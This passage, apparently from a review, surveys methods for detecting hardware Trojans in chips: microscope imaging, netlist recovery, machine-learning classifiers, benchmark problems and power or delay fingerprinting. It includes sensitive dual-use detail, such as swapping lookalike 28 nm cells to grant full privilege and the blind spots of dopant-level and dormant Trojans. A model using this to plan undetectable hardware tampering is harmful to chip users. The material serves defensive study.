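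| Puschner and colleagues: found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Puschner and colleagues: false positives | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues: found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Dorschel and colleagues: false positives | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all three missing cells, so the original images contained enough information to detect them. The main weakness was the first method's handling of noise. The second attempt was an easier test, though, because the first study's results were already public. The new method also did badly on the 65 nm images, where it mistook bright artefacts for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because the methods fail in different circumstances.

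The reanalysis also showed that image quality was only part of the problem. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cell types with the same width but different functions. The pairs' average similarity was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 nm and 40 nm and none at 65 nm.

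Nearly all the identical pairs are logical opposites. For example, an inverter flips its input and a buffer passes it on unchanged, but some inverters and buffers in the 28 nm library have their vias in the same places. When the researchers treated every cell in these pairs as if it had been swapped for its twin, their method missed most of the swaps. Sharper pictures of the vias would not help, and stripping the chip from the front to expose the lowest metal layer would help little because the cells' contacts are also in the same places.

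In simulations of Ibex, a small open-source processor, Dorschel and colleagues made the processor treat all software as fully privileged by swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout and three in a 65 nm layout. They did not manufacture either version. This Trojan is always on, so a test that checks whether the processor refuses a forbidden request would expose it. The researchers note that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

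A designer can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells. The researchers rebuilt the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert the banned cells, but they would no longer match the cells they replaced. In existing chips, analysts have to treat the cells in these pairs as unchecked. The problem also varies between libraries. Dorschel and colleagues cite a study that found no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library.

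### How the effort grows with the size of the chip

These experiments covered one or two square millimetres per chip, whereas a large neural accelerator can be around 800 mm². Imaging 0.962 mm² of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. At that speed, the same microscope would need about 30,000 hours to image an 800 mm² accelerator, or almost three and a half years running continuously.

The number of false positives would grow too. The 28 nm chip produced 360, and the same rate over 800 mm² would give about 300,000. At Dorschel and colleagues' false-positive rate for replaced cells, there would still be about 76,000, which is a lot to check by hand.

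The estimate of 30,000 hours is rough. Imaging time varied widely even among the four test chips, from about 12 hours per square millimetre at 65 nm to about 50 at 40 nm. Newer chips also have smaller features, which need finer pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. With one-nanometre pixels and two microseconds per pixel, imaging one square millimetre would take 23 days.

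The team used a general laboratory microscope. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the university that some electron microscopes are designed specifically for imaging chips. Some industrial models scan with many beams at once, and a laboratory with several microscopes could use each one to image part of the chip.

In an interview with COMPAMED, a medical-technology trade fair, Becker said a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He considered the procedure worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

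### The gap between published studies and current chips

The Bochum experiments stopped at 28 nm, a generation from around 2010, and few published studies cover newer chips. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 publications on chip reverse engineering that specified the manufacturing generation studied. Most covered chips between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012 for chips of 22 nm and below. None covered gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, which manufacturers introduced around 2022 and in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current.

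This count covers only public research, so some laboratories may be able to do more. Another 39 papers did not name a generation, and the review left out papers mainly about Trojans. Karadağ and colleagues also note that expensive equipment concentrates practical work in national security and supply-chain assurance, where results may never appear in a journal.

Public work on newer chips includes *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers thinned the silicon of a 10 nm chip to under 5 micrometres, removed the rest with a gas that stops at the insulating trenches, and then stripped the wiring with a beam of argon ions. Metals and insulators give off ultraviolet light at different wavelengths under the beam, so the researchers could tell when they had reached the next layer.

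The pictures were sharp enough to show individual vias. In one wiring layer, however, brightness varied along the metal lines, which made it hard for conventional software to extract the wiring. The work shows that a laboratory can prepare and image a 10 nm chip, but does not measure how many Trojan cells an analyst would find.

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in generations beyond 28 nm, because denser chips have more regular structures. This is still a hypothesis, since they base it on a single 28 nm library. If they are right, better microscopes alone will not be enough.

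### One dismantled chip and the rest of the batch

Becker said in the COMPAMED interview that the laboratory destroys the chips it examines, so its method can reveal a Trojan but cannot provide chips guaranteed to be free of one. He added that checking a few randomly chosen chips from a batch can show that a Trojan in the rest is very unlikely.

The strength of that inference depends on how the attacker made the change. A foundry prints chips through masks, stencils that carry the pattern of each layer. If someone tampers with the design file before the foundry makes the masks, the change normally appears in every chip, so one specimen is enough to look for it. Dorschel and colleagues consider this kind of attacker because a single person with access to the file could make the change.

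A foundry that alters only some of the chips is harder to catch. Suppose the buyer picks specimens at random from a large batch and wants a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The buyer needs 5 specimens if half the batch is altered, 29 if a tenth is altered, and 299 if one chip in a hundred is altered. At 36 hours each, imaging 299 specimens would take nearly 11,000 hours, even for regions as small as those on the 28 nm chip. These sample sizes assume that the analysts recognise the Trojan whenever they examine an altered chip.

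If the foundry or a distributor supplies the samples for inspection, the buyer learns little about the chips that arrive later. Laboratories may also need more specimens than statistical sampling requires, because mistakes in preparing them can't be undone. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

### X-ray imaging without taking the chip apart

X-rays pass through silicon, so in principle they could check every chip without destroying any. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam steps across the chip in overlapping spots. A detector records how the chip scatters the beam at each spot, and a computer reconstructs an image from these overlapping measurements. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture that includes the wiring.

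Holler and colleagues reconstructed part of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nm in a 2017 study cited in *SLS-2*, an account of an upgrade to the Swiss Light Source. More recently, a team that included Anthony Levi of the University of Southern California reached 4 nm, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*.

The main limits of X-ray imaging are the area it can cover and access to equipment. The region in the 2017 study was 10 micrometres across, and about 12,000 regions of that size would match the area that Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28 nm chip. Courbon (2019) compared reverse-engineering techniques and listed X-ray imaging as suitable for volumes of a few dozen cubic micrometres. The experiments also need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and few exist.

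Some X-ray studies also alter the chip. *BeST* (2026), a study of a new reconstruction method, includes measurements of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The researchers first exposed the silicon and thinned it from the back.

Laboratory X-ray instruments don't need a synchrotron, but they produce coarser images. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, generated X-rays by focusing an electron beam to a spot about 100 nm wide on a platinum layer. They imaged part of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out of the larger circuit, though they had to deposit the platinum on the wafer. *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024), a review of the sensitive detectors used in such instruments, describes plans to expand one instrument from 1,000 detector pixels to 3,000, which would improve contrast and shorten the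 measurement.

*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* aims to reduce the number of measurements needed to image a chip. Chips follow strict design rules, so software that already has information about what they usually look like can reconstruct one from less data. This is promising for checking ordinary manufacturing quality but risky for finding Trojans. If the software fills gaps with what is typical, its images could be least reliable where a chip is unusual.

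### Changes that the comparison cannot show

Comparing a chip with its layout misses any Trojan that was already in the layout. Microscope images can help find such a Trojan only if analysts use them to recover the circuit and judge what its logic does.

Imaging only the lowest layer also leaves the wiring unchecked. Added gates normally show up there because they need transistors, but only rerouting existing wires leaves every cell unchanged. Comparing all the layers would catch such rerouting, but it requires many more images and more difficult preparation. Analysts also have to distinguish malicious changes from the harmless metal shapes that foundries add to even out the layers.

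Changes that do not alter any shapes are the hardest to see. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni and colleagues described Trojans that alter only the dopants. The cells keep their outlines and vias, so comparing shapes cannot detect these Trojans.

A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can make some of these differences visible. It is still unclear whether this works across a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes detecting dopant changes as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large designs in modern technologies. Dorschel and colleagues also expect uniform dopant-sensitive images of an entire chip to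 be costly and hard to obtain.

The order of the preparation steps also matters, because removing the silicon removes the dopants. DiBattista and colleagues examined the doped regions of their 10 nm chip before etching, using brightness differences that depend on the silicon's electrical properties. This showed the wells, which are large areas containing many transistors of one kind. A change to a few transistors would be much smaller. Dorschel and colleagues therefore suggest dopant-sensitive imaging as an extra check where the need for assurance justifies the cost.

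## Recovering the netlist and searching it for malicious logic

Without a trusted layout, analysts cannot check a chip's images cell by cell, but they can reconstruct its netlist from the images and search it for logic that does not belong. This could expose even a Trojan that the designer built in.

The work has two parts, recovering the netlist and interpreting it. Karadağ and colleagues review both, while *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) concentrates on interpretation. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026), a study of one interpretation method, describes recovery as a mature procedure and interpretation as a young field. Karadağ and colleagues are less confident about recovery. They point to the shortage of published work on recent chips, report that no software yet recognises wires and gates reliably across different chips, and expect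 analysts to keep correcting the results by hand.

### From images to a netlist

The cell check in the previous section needed pictures of only one layer, but recovering a netlist requires pictures of every layer. Software then has to stitch, stack and label the pictures and trace the wires through them.

Stitching joins the overlapping pictures of one layer, as in the cell check. The software can adjust groups of pictures together so that small errors do not add up across the layer. To stack the finished layers, analysts or software pick points that should line up in two adjacent layers and warp one image until they do.

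The software then labels each part of an image, for example as a wire, a via or a transistor gate. Analysts once did this by crawling over large printed photographs. Simple programs separate metal from insulator by brightness, and better ones also use the manufacturing rules for wire width and spacing. Software can recognise standard cells by comparing them with templates, but an analyst without the design may have no templates and must first build a library of them from patterns that recur in the images.

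Machine learning now does much of this labelling, but it needs many labelled examples, and companies rarely release images of their chips. Some researchers generate artificial images from layout files instead. A model trained on images of one chip often does badly on another because the materials, shapes and microscope settings differ.

Finally, the software follows each wire through its vias and records which gate outputs feed which gate inputs. If it has recognised whole cells, their functions are already known. If it has recognised only transistors, it has to work out each gate's function from how its transistors connect.

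### How an early mistake reaches the netlist

Each step normally treats the previous step's output as correct. According to Karadağ and colleagues, most labelling programs assume error-free images and almost all interpretation methods assume an error-free netlist. If uneven etching leaves residue on part of a metal layer, for example, the residue darkens the image, the labelling software marks a gap in a wire, and the tracing software records two nets where the chip has one. If the labelling software instead mistakes residue between two wires for metal, the netlist gains a connection that does not exist.

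Even a low error rate adds up over many connections. Suppose the software reads each connection correctly 99.9% of the time, and the logic that feeds each bit of a 32-bit number passes through 20 connections. If the errors are independent, the software would recover the logic for one bit correctly about 98% of the time, but for all 32 bits only about 53% of the time.

The usual scores for labelling software measure how well the labelled pixels match the true ones, so they can miss errors that change the circuit. A one-pixel gap across a wire barely lowers the score, but it disconnects the gates on either side. Researchers have proposed counting electrically significant differences instead, but few studies do so.

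Software can catch some mistakes in reading the chip images by looking for wires that break the manufacturing rules. Others may be easier to fix in the netlist, where a gate input connected to nothing is an obvious sign of a misreading. A misread via can also create the kind of odd connection that an analyst searching for a Trojan looks for, so the analyst has to go back to the images to check whether it is real.

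### Making sense of the gates

A recovered netlist of the adder chip would list a few hundred gates under arbitrary names. Nothing would mark the few dozen that check for the attacker's chosen pair of numbers. A processor's netlist would list hundreds of thousands of gates or more. Researchers call such a netlist a "sea of gates". It lacks the designer's names and division into modules, so the analyst has to rebuild some of that structure.

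Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues developed an early set of algorithms that find components such as counters, adders and blocks of registers in an unstructured netlist. Karadağ and colleagues divide netlist analysis into grouping gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm, and interpreting it in context. Analysts move back and forth between these tasks. *CRESS* (2026), a framework for rating reverse-engineering attacks, describes the process as exploratory and dependent on what the analyst wants to know.

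Analysts often start with registers. A register is a row of flip-flops that each store one bit and together store one number. Flip-flops in the same register usually receive data from the same places and send it to the same places. A program called DANA groups flip-flops using this pattern and shared clock signals.

LADA also uses the position of each flip-flop, which analysts already know from imaging the chip. Design software tends to place the bits of a register close together to keep wires short. Position alone is unreliable because registers can overlap or spread across the chip, so LADA combines it with the connections in the netlist.

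Xu and Pagliarini compared the two programs using a score that is 1 when the groups match the designer's registers exactly. Across nine designs, DANA averaged 0.86 and LADA 0.95. The gain was largest on a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function, where DANA scored 0.67 and LADA 0.99. On the largest design, with 22,203 flip-flops, the score rose only from 0.928 to 0.934. The netlists and positions came from design software, so the experiment does not show how well LADA would handle errors in data recovered from a real chip.

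Once analysts have a group of gates, they try to identify it by comparing its structure or behaviour with a library of known blocks. If they suspect that a block is an adder, a solver can check whether it matches a correct adder for every possible input.

This check can reveal a Trojan's unknown trigger. Suppose the analyst isolates the adder from the first section, including the extra gates, and uses a solver to check whether it always adds correctly. The solver analyzes the logic instead of trying all 2<sup>64</sup> input pairs, and it would find the one pair that gives a wrong sum, which is the trigger. However, the check works only if the netlist is correct, the analyst has included the extra gates in the block, and the block's correct behavior is clearly defined, which is true of adders but not of much of a processor's control logic.

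Control logic determines what a circuit does next. It usually contains state machines, circuits that step through a fixed set of states. The next state depends on the current one, so analysts look for flip-flops whose outputs feed back to their inputs through other gates. Karadağ and colleagues note that many published methods rely on finding a small, separate loop, but feedback in real designs often joins control and data logic in one large loop.

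Few researchers have worked on the later tasks. One group combined hand tracing with simulation to turn a recovered circuit into a Python program that behaves the same way, but people still had to work out what the program was for. Analysts need to know the purpose of unexplained logic to tell whether it is a Trojan, a forgotten test feature or an ordinary function that the datasheet omits.

### Classifiers that flag suspicious gates

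Some researchers skip most of this interpretation and train software to pick out gates or nets that resemble known Trojans. This software is mostly meant for netlists that vendors deliver before manufacture. In principle it could also search a recovered netlist, but none of the studies described below tested that.

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) re-examines an influential classifier by Hasegawa and colleagues that describes each net with five numbers. One is the number of inputs to the gates two steps upstream, which tends to be high where a trigger combines many signals. The other four are the distances to the nearest flip-flop in each direction and to the nearest chip input and output. The classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers suggest a Trojan.

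Hasegawa and colleagues reported that their classifier flagged 82.6% of the Trojan nets (its recall). Whitten and colleagues calculated from the published tables that 5.13% of its flags were correct (its precision). On average, the classifier flagged about half of the harmless nets.

Even a much better classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones when Trojan gates are rare. In the benchmark circuits that Whitten and colleagues used, harmless gates outnumbered Trojan gates by 158 to 1. In a netlist with 100 Trojan gates and 15,800 harmless ones, a classifier that found 90 of the Trojan gates and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 158 false ones, for a precision of 36%.

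The researchers' own classifier reached 48% precision and 69% recall. Among 11,392 test gates, it found 50 of the 72 Trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms. At that rate, a netlist with a million gates would produce about 4,700 false alarms. An analyst might be able to check that many, since Trojan gates tend to connect to each other and isolated flags deserve less attention. The test was fairly easy because the researchers split the gates at random, so the classifier had trained on other gates from the same circuits.

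Graph neural networks replace hand-picked measurements with learned ones. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) treats each wire as a node in a graph and describes it by the types of gates around it and how they connect. The neural network repeatedly combines each wire's description with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to the most relevant neighbours, and labels the wire as Trojan or harmless.

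Other systems classify the whole circuit as clean or infected. Whitten and colleagues cite one called HT-Pred, which did so with 98.95% accuracy. About half of its circuits were infected, a much higher share than among real chips on the market. If one design in 1,000 carried a Trojan and the error rate were the same for clean and infected designs, about 91 of every 100 alarms would be false. After an alarm, the analyst would also still have to search the entire circuit.

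Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, do not use labelled Trojans. Their software learns which connections are typical of the netlist under examination and ranks its nodes, which are simple logic elements, by how unusual their connections are. The largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, of which 171 belonged to a Trojan. The top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of the Trojan nodes. That is far better than chance, but an analyst would have to inspect about 987,000 nodes to find 154 Trojan nodes, or about 6,400 for each one found.

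Legitimate logic can look unusual too. Popryho and colleagues list circuits for testing, managing power and switching off the clock in idle parts of a chip. The public circuits in their experiment contained no test logic. Popryho and colleagues suggest that companies remove it with existing scripts before the search, but an analyst with a recovered netlist would first have to identify the test gates.

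### The age and origin of the benchmark circuits

Most of these results depend on the public Trust-Hub collection. Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) explain in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* that research groups had been testing detectors on their own Trojans, using different assumptions and scoring, so nobody could compare the results. The Trust-Hub researchers identified vulnerable parts of existing circuits and inserted Trojans there by hand, designing them to escape standard manufacturing tests.

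Trust-Hub's collection of Trojans became the field's standard. Trust-Hub (2023) reported 36 downloads a day between July 2020 and March 2023, with Trojan benchmarks among the most popular items. But the circuits that host the Trojans are old and small. Many gate-level examples use circuits from ISCAS-89, a set published in 1989 for work on chip testing. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 netlists built on five host circuits, four of them from ISCAS-89. The average netlist size per host ranged from about 215 gates, for a serial interface, to about 6,500.

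In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examined 83 of the 106 Trojan benchmarks then in the collection and accepted only three as hardware Trojans. To qualify, a benchmark had to work as documented, do something harmful that an attacker could deliberately set off, stay hidden from the customer, and survive the software that turns code into gates.

The figure of three in 83 is less serious than it sounds for someone searching a recovered netlist. Most of the designs were source code, and Krieg imagined a customer reading the files from a dishonest vendor. One design failed partly because its infected version came with five extra files, which that customer would notice but which would not exist in a finished chip. Krieg's finding that many benchmarks contain malicious code that cannot become hardware matters more, because such a Trojan could never be in a chip.

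The field has no confirmed attacks to learn from, so every benchmark is based on its makers' guesses about how attackers behave. Detectors do worse on Trojans designed to evade detection than their scores on standard benchmarks suggest. As early as 2018, *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* reported that a leading detector performed poorly on newly generated circuits.

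### Scores on an unfamiliar circuit

Trust-Hub contains several versions of some host circuits, each with a different Trojan. A classifier trained on one version and tested on another has already seen nearly all of the test version's harmless gates during training. In the four host families with more than one version, Xiao and colleagues found that all but two of 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

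They measured how much this helps by keeping the classifiers and their settings fixed and changing only the choice of test gates. In the easiest test, they mixed the gates from all 16 netlists and held back a random tenth at a time. They then held back one whole netlist, leaving other versions of the same host circuit in the training data, and finally held back every version of a host circuit. The table gives averages across the five host families for two common types of classifier. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

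| What the classifier had not seen | Random forest: Trojan gates found | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: Trojan gates found | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the gates | 85% | 0.914 | 94% | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist | 57% | 0.636 | 73% | 0.732 |
| Every version of a host circuit | 39% | 0.460 | 55% | 0.464 |

False alarms also rose. XGBoost flagged 0.11% of harmless gates in the easiest test and 0.74% in the hardest, which would mean about 7,400 false alarms in a netlist with a million gates. The drop appeared in all five families and persisted when the researchers changed the random seeds or removed questionable files. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that five families are too few to predict how far a score would fall on a new chip. They also tested only classifiers that use hand-picked measurements.

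SALTY is the main evidence that detectors can work on unfamiliar circuits. Mahfuz and colleagues kept each test circuit's relatives out of training and still found 98.5% of Trojan wires on average, while clearing 98.1% of harmless ones. They also checked eight earlier detectors and found that six had trained on relatives of their test circuits. Perhaps SALTY's richer description of each wire's surroundings carries over better to new circuits.

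The SALTY result may be too optimistic, though. The software found 98.5% of Trojan wires when the size of the neighbourhood it examines was set to 7, but only 70% at 5 and 91% at 10. These scores come from the same 16 test circuits as the headline result, so they do not show that 7 would also be the best setting on other circuits. The circuits came from the same five host families that Xiao and colleagues used, so even an unseen circuit was a small one from Trust-Hub.

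### The Seeker's Dilemma

Most benchmark tests reveal that the circuit contains a Trojan, which a real analyst would not know. In *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) compare this to a game of hide-and-seek in which the seeker knows that somebody is hiding. They propose a test in which the circuit may not contain a Trojan, so the analyst also has to decide when to stop looking.

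Their benchmark, Seeker1, mixes clean and infected versions of eight small public circuits. The researchers rewrote the circuits in 18 ways that change the arrangement of gates but not their function, so a detector cannot simply compare a circuit with the public original. They propose that several research groups each keep a set of such circuits, score others' detectors once a month, and publish the answers only after three years, so that developers could not tune their detectors to known answers.

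Sarihi and colleagues tested HW2VEC, a tool that uses a graph neural network, on the benchmark. It detected nearly all the infected circuits in their original form. After the rewriting, it detected between 0% and 80%, depending on the circuit and the method of rewriting. When the researchers added 16 clean designs to the tool's training data, this fell to between 0% and 20%, because the tool then classified most circuits as clean.

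HW2VEC also raised alarms on clean circuits. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, reports average false-positive rates of 80%, 45% and 40% for clean versions of three circuits, and under 20% for the others. HW2VEC was originally trained on only 37 designs, 26 of them infected, so these results are better evidence about a thinly trained detector than about graph neural networks in general.

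To combine both kinds of mistake in one number, Sarihi and colleagues use a confidence score:

confidence = (1 − FP) / (1/α + FN)

FP is the share of clean circuits the detector flags, FN is the share of infected circuits it misses, and α is how many times worse the user considers a missed Trojan than a false alarm. With α set to 10, a perfect detector scores 10, one that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags nothing scores about 0.91. HW2VEC scored 3.33 with its original training data and 1.66 with the extra clean designs. The formula does not include how common infected circuits are, so a buyer who expects very few would need to estimate separately how many alarms would be false.

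### Repeating the published results

Karadağ and colleagues examined whether this kind of work could be reproduced. They looked for public software, images or data in the 187 papers they reviewed, found 30 such artifacts, and could reproduce the key results of only seven.

Two research assistants spent at least six hours on any artifact before giving up on it, and one of the researchers checked each verdict. Five artifacts were no longer accessible or never arrived on request. All 20 available tools ran, although 14 needed adjustments first. The assistants could test the claims of 18 papers and succeeded with seven (39%). Most failures happened because missing circuits, images, labels or scoring software prevented the assistants from checking a result, so these failures are not evidence against the papers' claims.

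The seven papers make up 4% of the 187. Most of the others came with nothing to test, so they are not necessarily wrong. The review left out papers mainly about Trojans, so the audit covers methods for recovering and interpreting netlists and does not measure how many of the Trojan classifiers' results hold up.

The proportion of papers with public artifacts rose from 9% of those published up to 2020 to 24% of those from 2021 to 2025. Sharing is rarer in defence and industry, where practical experience is likely to be greatest. Only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations came with public artifacts, compared with 19% of the rest. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency without access to a contractor's tools and data has to take the contractor's results on trust.

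## Laboratory measurements of power, electromagnetic emission and delay

Recovering a netlist destroys the chip. A laboratory can instead look for signs of extra circuitry by measuring a chip's power use, electromagnetic emission and signal delays while it runs, which leaves the chip intact.

### How added logic affects a measurement

A chip's power use is roughly the sum of what its gates draw when they switch and what they leak all the time:

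P = E × N × f + I<sub>leak</sub> × V

Here E is the energy a gate uses to switch, N is the number of gates that switch in each clock cycle, f is the clock frequency, I<sub>leak</sub> is the total leakage current and V is the supply voltage. Added gates always raise the leakage, and they also raise N if their inputs change. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, suggests changing the clock frequency to look for Trojans. Halving the frequency halves the switching power but leaves the leakage unchanged.

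Electromagnetic probes pick up changes in current, so they cannot detect a Trojan that draws only a steady leakage current. Delay measurements can reveal a Trojan gate in a signal's path. They can also reveal a gate that only reads the signal, because its input adds capacitance to the wire and slows the signal slightly.

Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, measured some of these effects on FPGAs, chips whose logic users can reprogram. They spread 60 ring oscillators across the chip. A ring oscillator is a small loop of gates that flips back and forth at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. To imitate a Trojan, they programmed a 64-bit register around one of the oscillators.

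With the register in place but its clock off, the nearest oscillator's period grew by 150 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the others' by about 20. Turning on the register's clock added only another 5 to 9 picoseconds. The imitation Trojan's presence therefore affected the oscillators more than its switching did, at least at the experiment's 50 MHz clock speed. However, the oscillators' periods differed by more than 500 picoseconds between two boards with the same design.

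### How quiet a dormant Trojan is

An always-on Trojan is the easiest to measure, since it affects every measurement. Dormant Trojans vary much more in how easy they are to measure. Some have trigger logic that switches all the time. A counter that waits for a certain number of clock cycles changes state on every cycle, even if the payload won't activate for months. In the adder example, the gates that read the input bits keep switching as new numbers arrive, although the gate that activates the payload almost never does.

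Other dormant Trojans are nearly static. If a trigger reads only rare nets, its inputs seldom change, so it adds a little leakage and slows a few signals slightly. These Trojans are much harder to detect than those with triggers that switch often, but papers that report detecting "dormant" Trojans often do not separate the two.

### Fingerprinting trusted chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues described the standard approach in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The tester measures a few chips while they run a fixed set of inputs, then takes them apart to confirm that they are clean. These measurements show how much clean chips differ from one another, and the tester flags any other chip that falls outside this range when measured in the same way.

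The researchers tested the idea on simulated encryption circuits. According to UNM, the Trojans ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the circuit's size, and process variation was 2%, 5% or 7.5%. The researchers' software searched for combinations of readings that barely differ between clean chips, so that a Trojan would stand out. They reported finding Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. Lecomte and colleagues point out that the simulations left out measurement noise.

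Process variation can hide a small Trojan. Suppose the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 2%, and a Trojan adds 0.25%, or an eighth of a standard deviation. A tester who accepts 5% false positives sets the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above the average. About 6% of infected chips would then set off the alarm, compared with 5% of clean ones, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a Trojan.

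The table shows how the result changes with the size of the Trojan and the spread among clean chips, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

| Power added by the Trojan | Infected chips caught, 2% spread | Infected chips caught, 0.3% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6% | 21% |
| 1% | 13% | 95% |
| 2% | 26% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 80% | Over 99% |

Measuring each chip many times does not help much. Averaging 10,000 readings reduces 1% instrument noise to 0.01%, but if a chip naturally draws 2% more power than the average chip, that difference remains. The tester has to reduce the spread between chips or make the Trojan's effect larger.

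### Measuring one region at a time

Measuring a small part of the chip can enlarge the Trojan's relative effect. A Trojan that adds 0.25% to the whole chip's current adds 25% to the current of its own region if that region draws a hundredth of the total.

Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) tried a version of this on 45 real chips made with IBM's 65 nm process. According to UNM, they measured the steady current through four supply pads at once. The chips contained thousands of test cells, and the researchers could switch on a transistor in any of them to draw extra current, as a Trojan would. They tested ten levels of extra current at each of nine locations on every chip, which gave 4,050 measurements with an imitation Trojan and 45 without.

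They then plotted the current through one pad against the current through another. If a clean chip leaks 5% more than average everywhere, both currents rise together and its point moves along a line. A Trojan near one pad raises that pad's current more than the other's, which moves the point off the line. The researchers flagged points more than three standard deviations from the line.

Electrical resistance between the supply and the pads also differed between chips, which made the line less distinct. Small calibration circuits built under each pad measured this difference, and correcting for it revealed more of the imitation Trojans. These results are some of the best evidence from manufactured chips, but the extra current was simpler than a real Trojan's, and a buyer cannot add calibration circuits to a finished chip.

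### Combining quantities

Power and speed tend to vary together, because faster transistors usually draw more current. In 2010, Narasimhan and colleagues used this relationship to separate Trojans from process variation. If a chip draws more current than its speed would predict, the excess is suspicious. In the example above, if a tester could use a chip's speed to narrow the spread in its expected current from 2% to 0.3%, the share of infected chips caught would rise from 6% to 21%. Lecomte and colleagues caution that a chip's maximum speed is difficult to measure.

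### Measuring the delay of individual paths

Measuring delay is another way to make a small Trojan's relative effect larger. If a signal passes through 20 similar gates and an attacker adds one more to its path, the signal takes about 5% longer, no matter how big the rest of the chip is.

In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris applied this idea to simulated copies of a small encryption circuit. They generated 990 clean and 800 infected chips, randomly varying the gate delays by up to 7.5%. They ran 163 test patterns on each chip and timed each of its 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced each chip's delays to a point in three dimensions and drew the smallest convex surface that enclosed the clean chips' points. They treated a chip as genuine only if its points fell inside or near all 64 surfaces.

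Three of the four Trojans were comparators the size of about four simple gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. They placed a gate in a signal's path, and the method caught all of them. The fourth, a counter about six times larger, read a signal without interrupting it and was harder to detect. Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed further development for this type. In delay measurements, a Trojan's point of connection can matter more than its size.

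Each simulated chip used a single varied cell library, so all gates of the same type on a chip were equally fast or slow. Gate speed also varies across a real chip, which would make infected chips harder to tell from clean ones. UNM adds that Jin and Makris assumed that a tester could measure delays very precisely.

### Tests that stir the trigger

The tester can also try to make the Trojan more active. MERO, the test generator described earlier, drives each rare net to its rare value many times. Even if this never fires an eight-net trigger, gates inside the trigger can switch when one or two of its nets change, and each switch draws current. MERS, published in 2016, adapts this kind of test generation to side channels.

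A power test therefore does not need to make all the trigger conditions hold at once, which is the hardest problem for functional tests. UNM notes that partial activation is enough for methods that measure switching current, though more activations are better. The tests should also keep switching activity in the rest of the chip low, since the Trojan's current is easier to see against a small background.

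Power measurements can confirm that a Trojan has been triggered, but triggering it is still difficult. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, used random inputs on FPGAs and power measurements to look for active Trojans. Activation changed power use by a statistically significant amount, but random search was an impractical way to find the trigger.

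### Comparing whole batches

Because process variation differs from chip to chip, averaging over many chips can reduce its effect, which averaging repeated readings of one chip cannot do. Lecomte and colleagues use this to test a whole production batch. They subtract the average oscillator reading, then compare each location's average in the new batch with the same location in a trusted batch. A Trojan in every chip shifts the readings at one location, while random variation tends to cancel out.

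A tester who measures only total power may need many chips. In the earlier example, the tester would need about 1,400 chips in each batch to detect a 0.25% increase 95% of the time with 5% false positives. This assumes that the batches have no other systematic difference, such as a small change in the manufacturing process. Local sensors reduce the number of chips needed because the Trojan has a larger effect on their readings.

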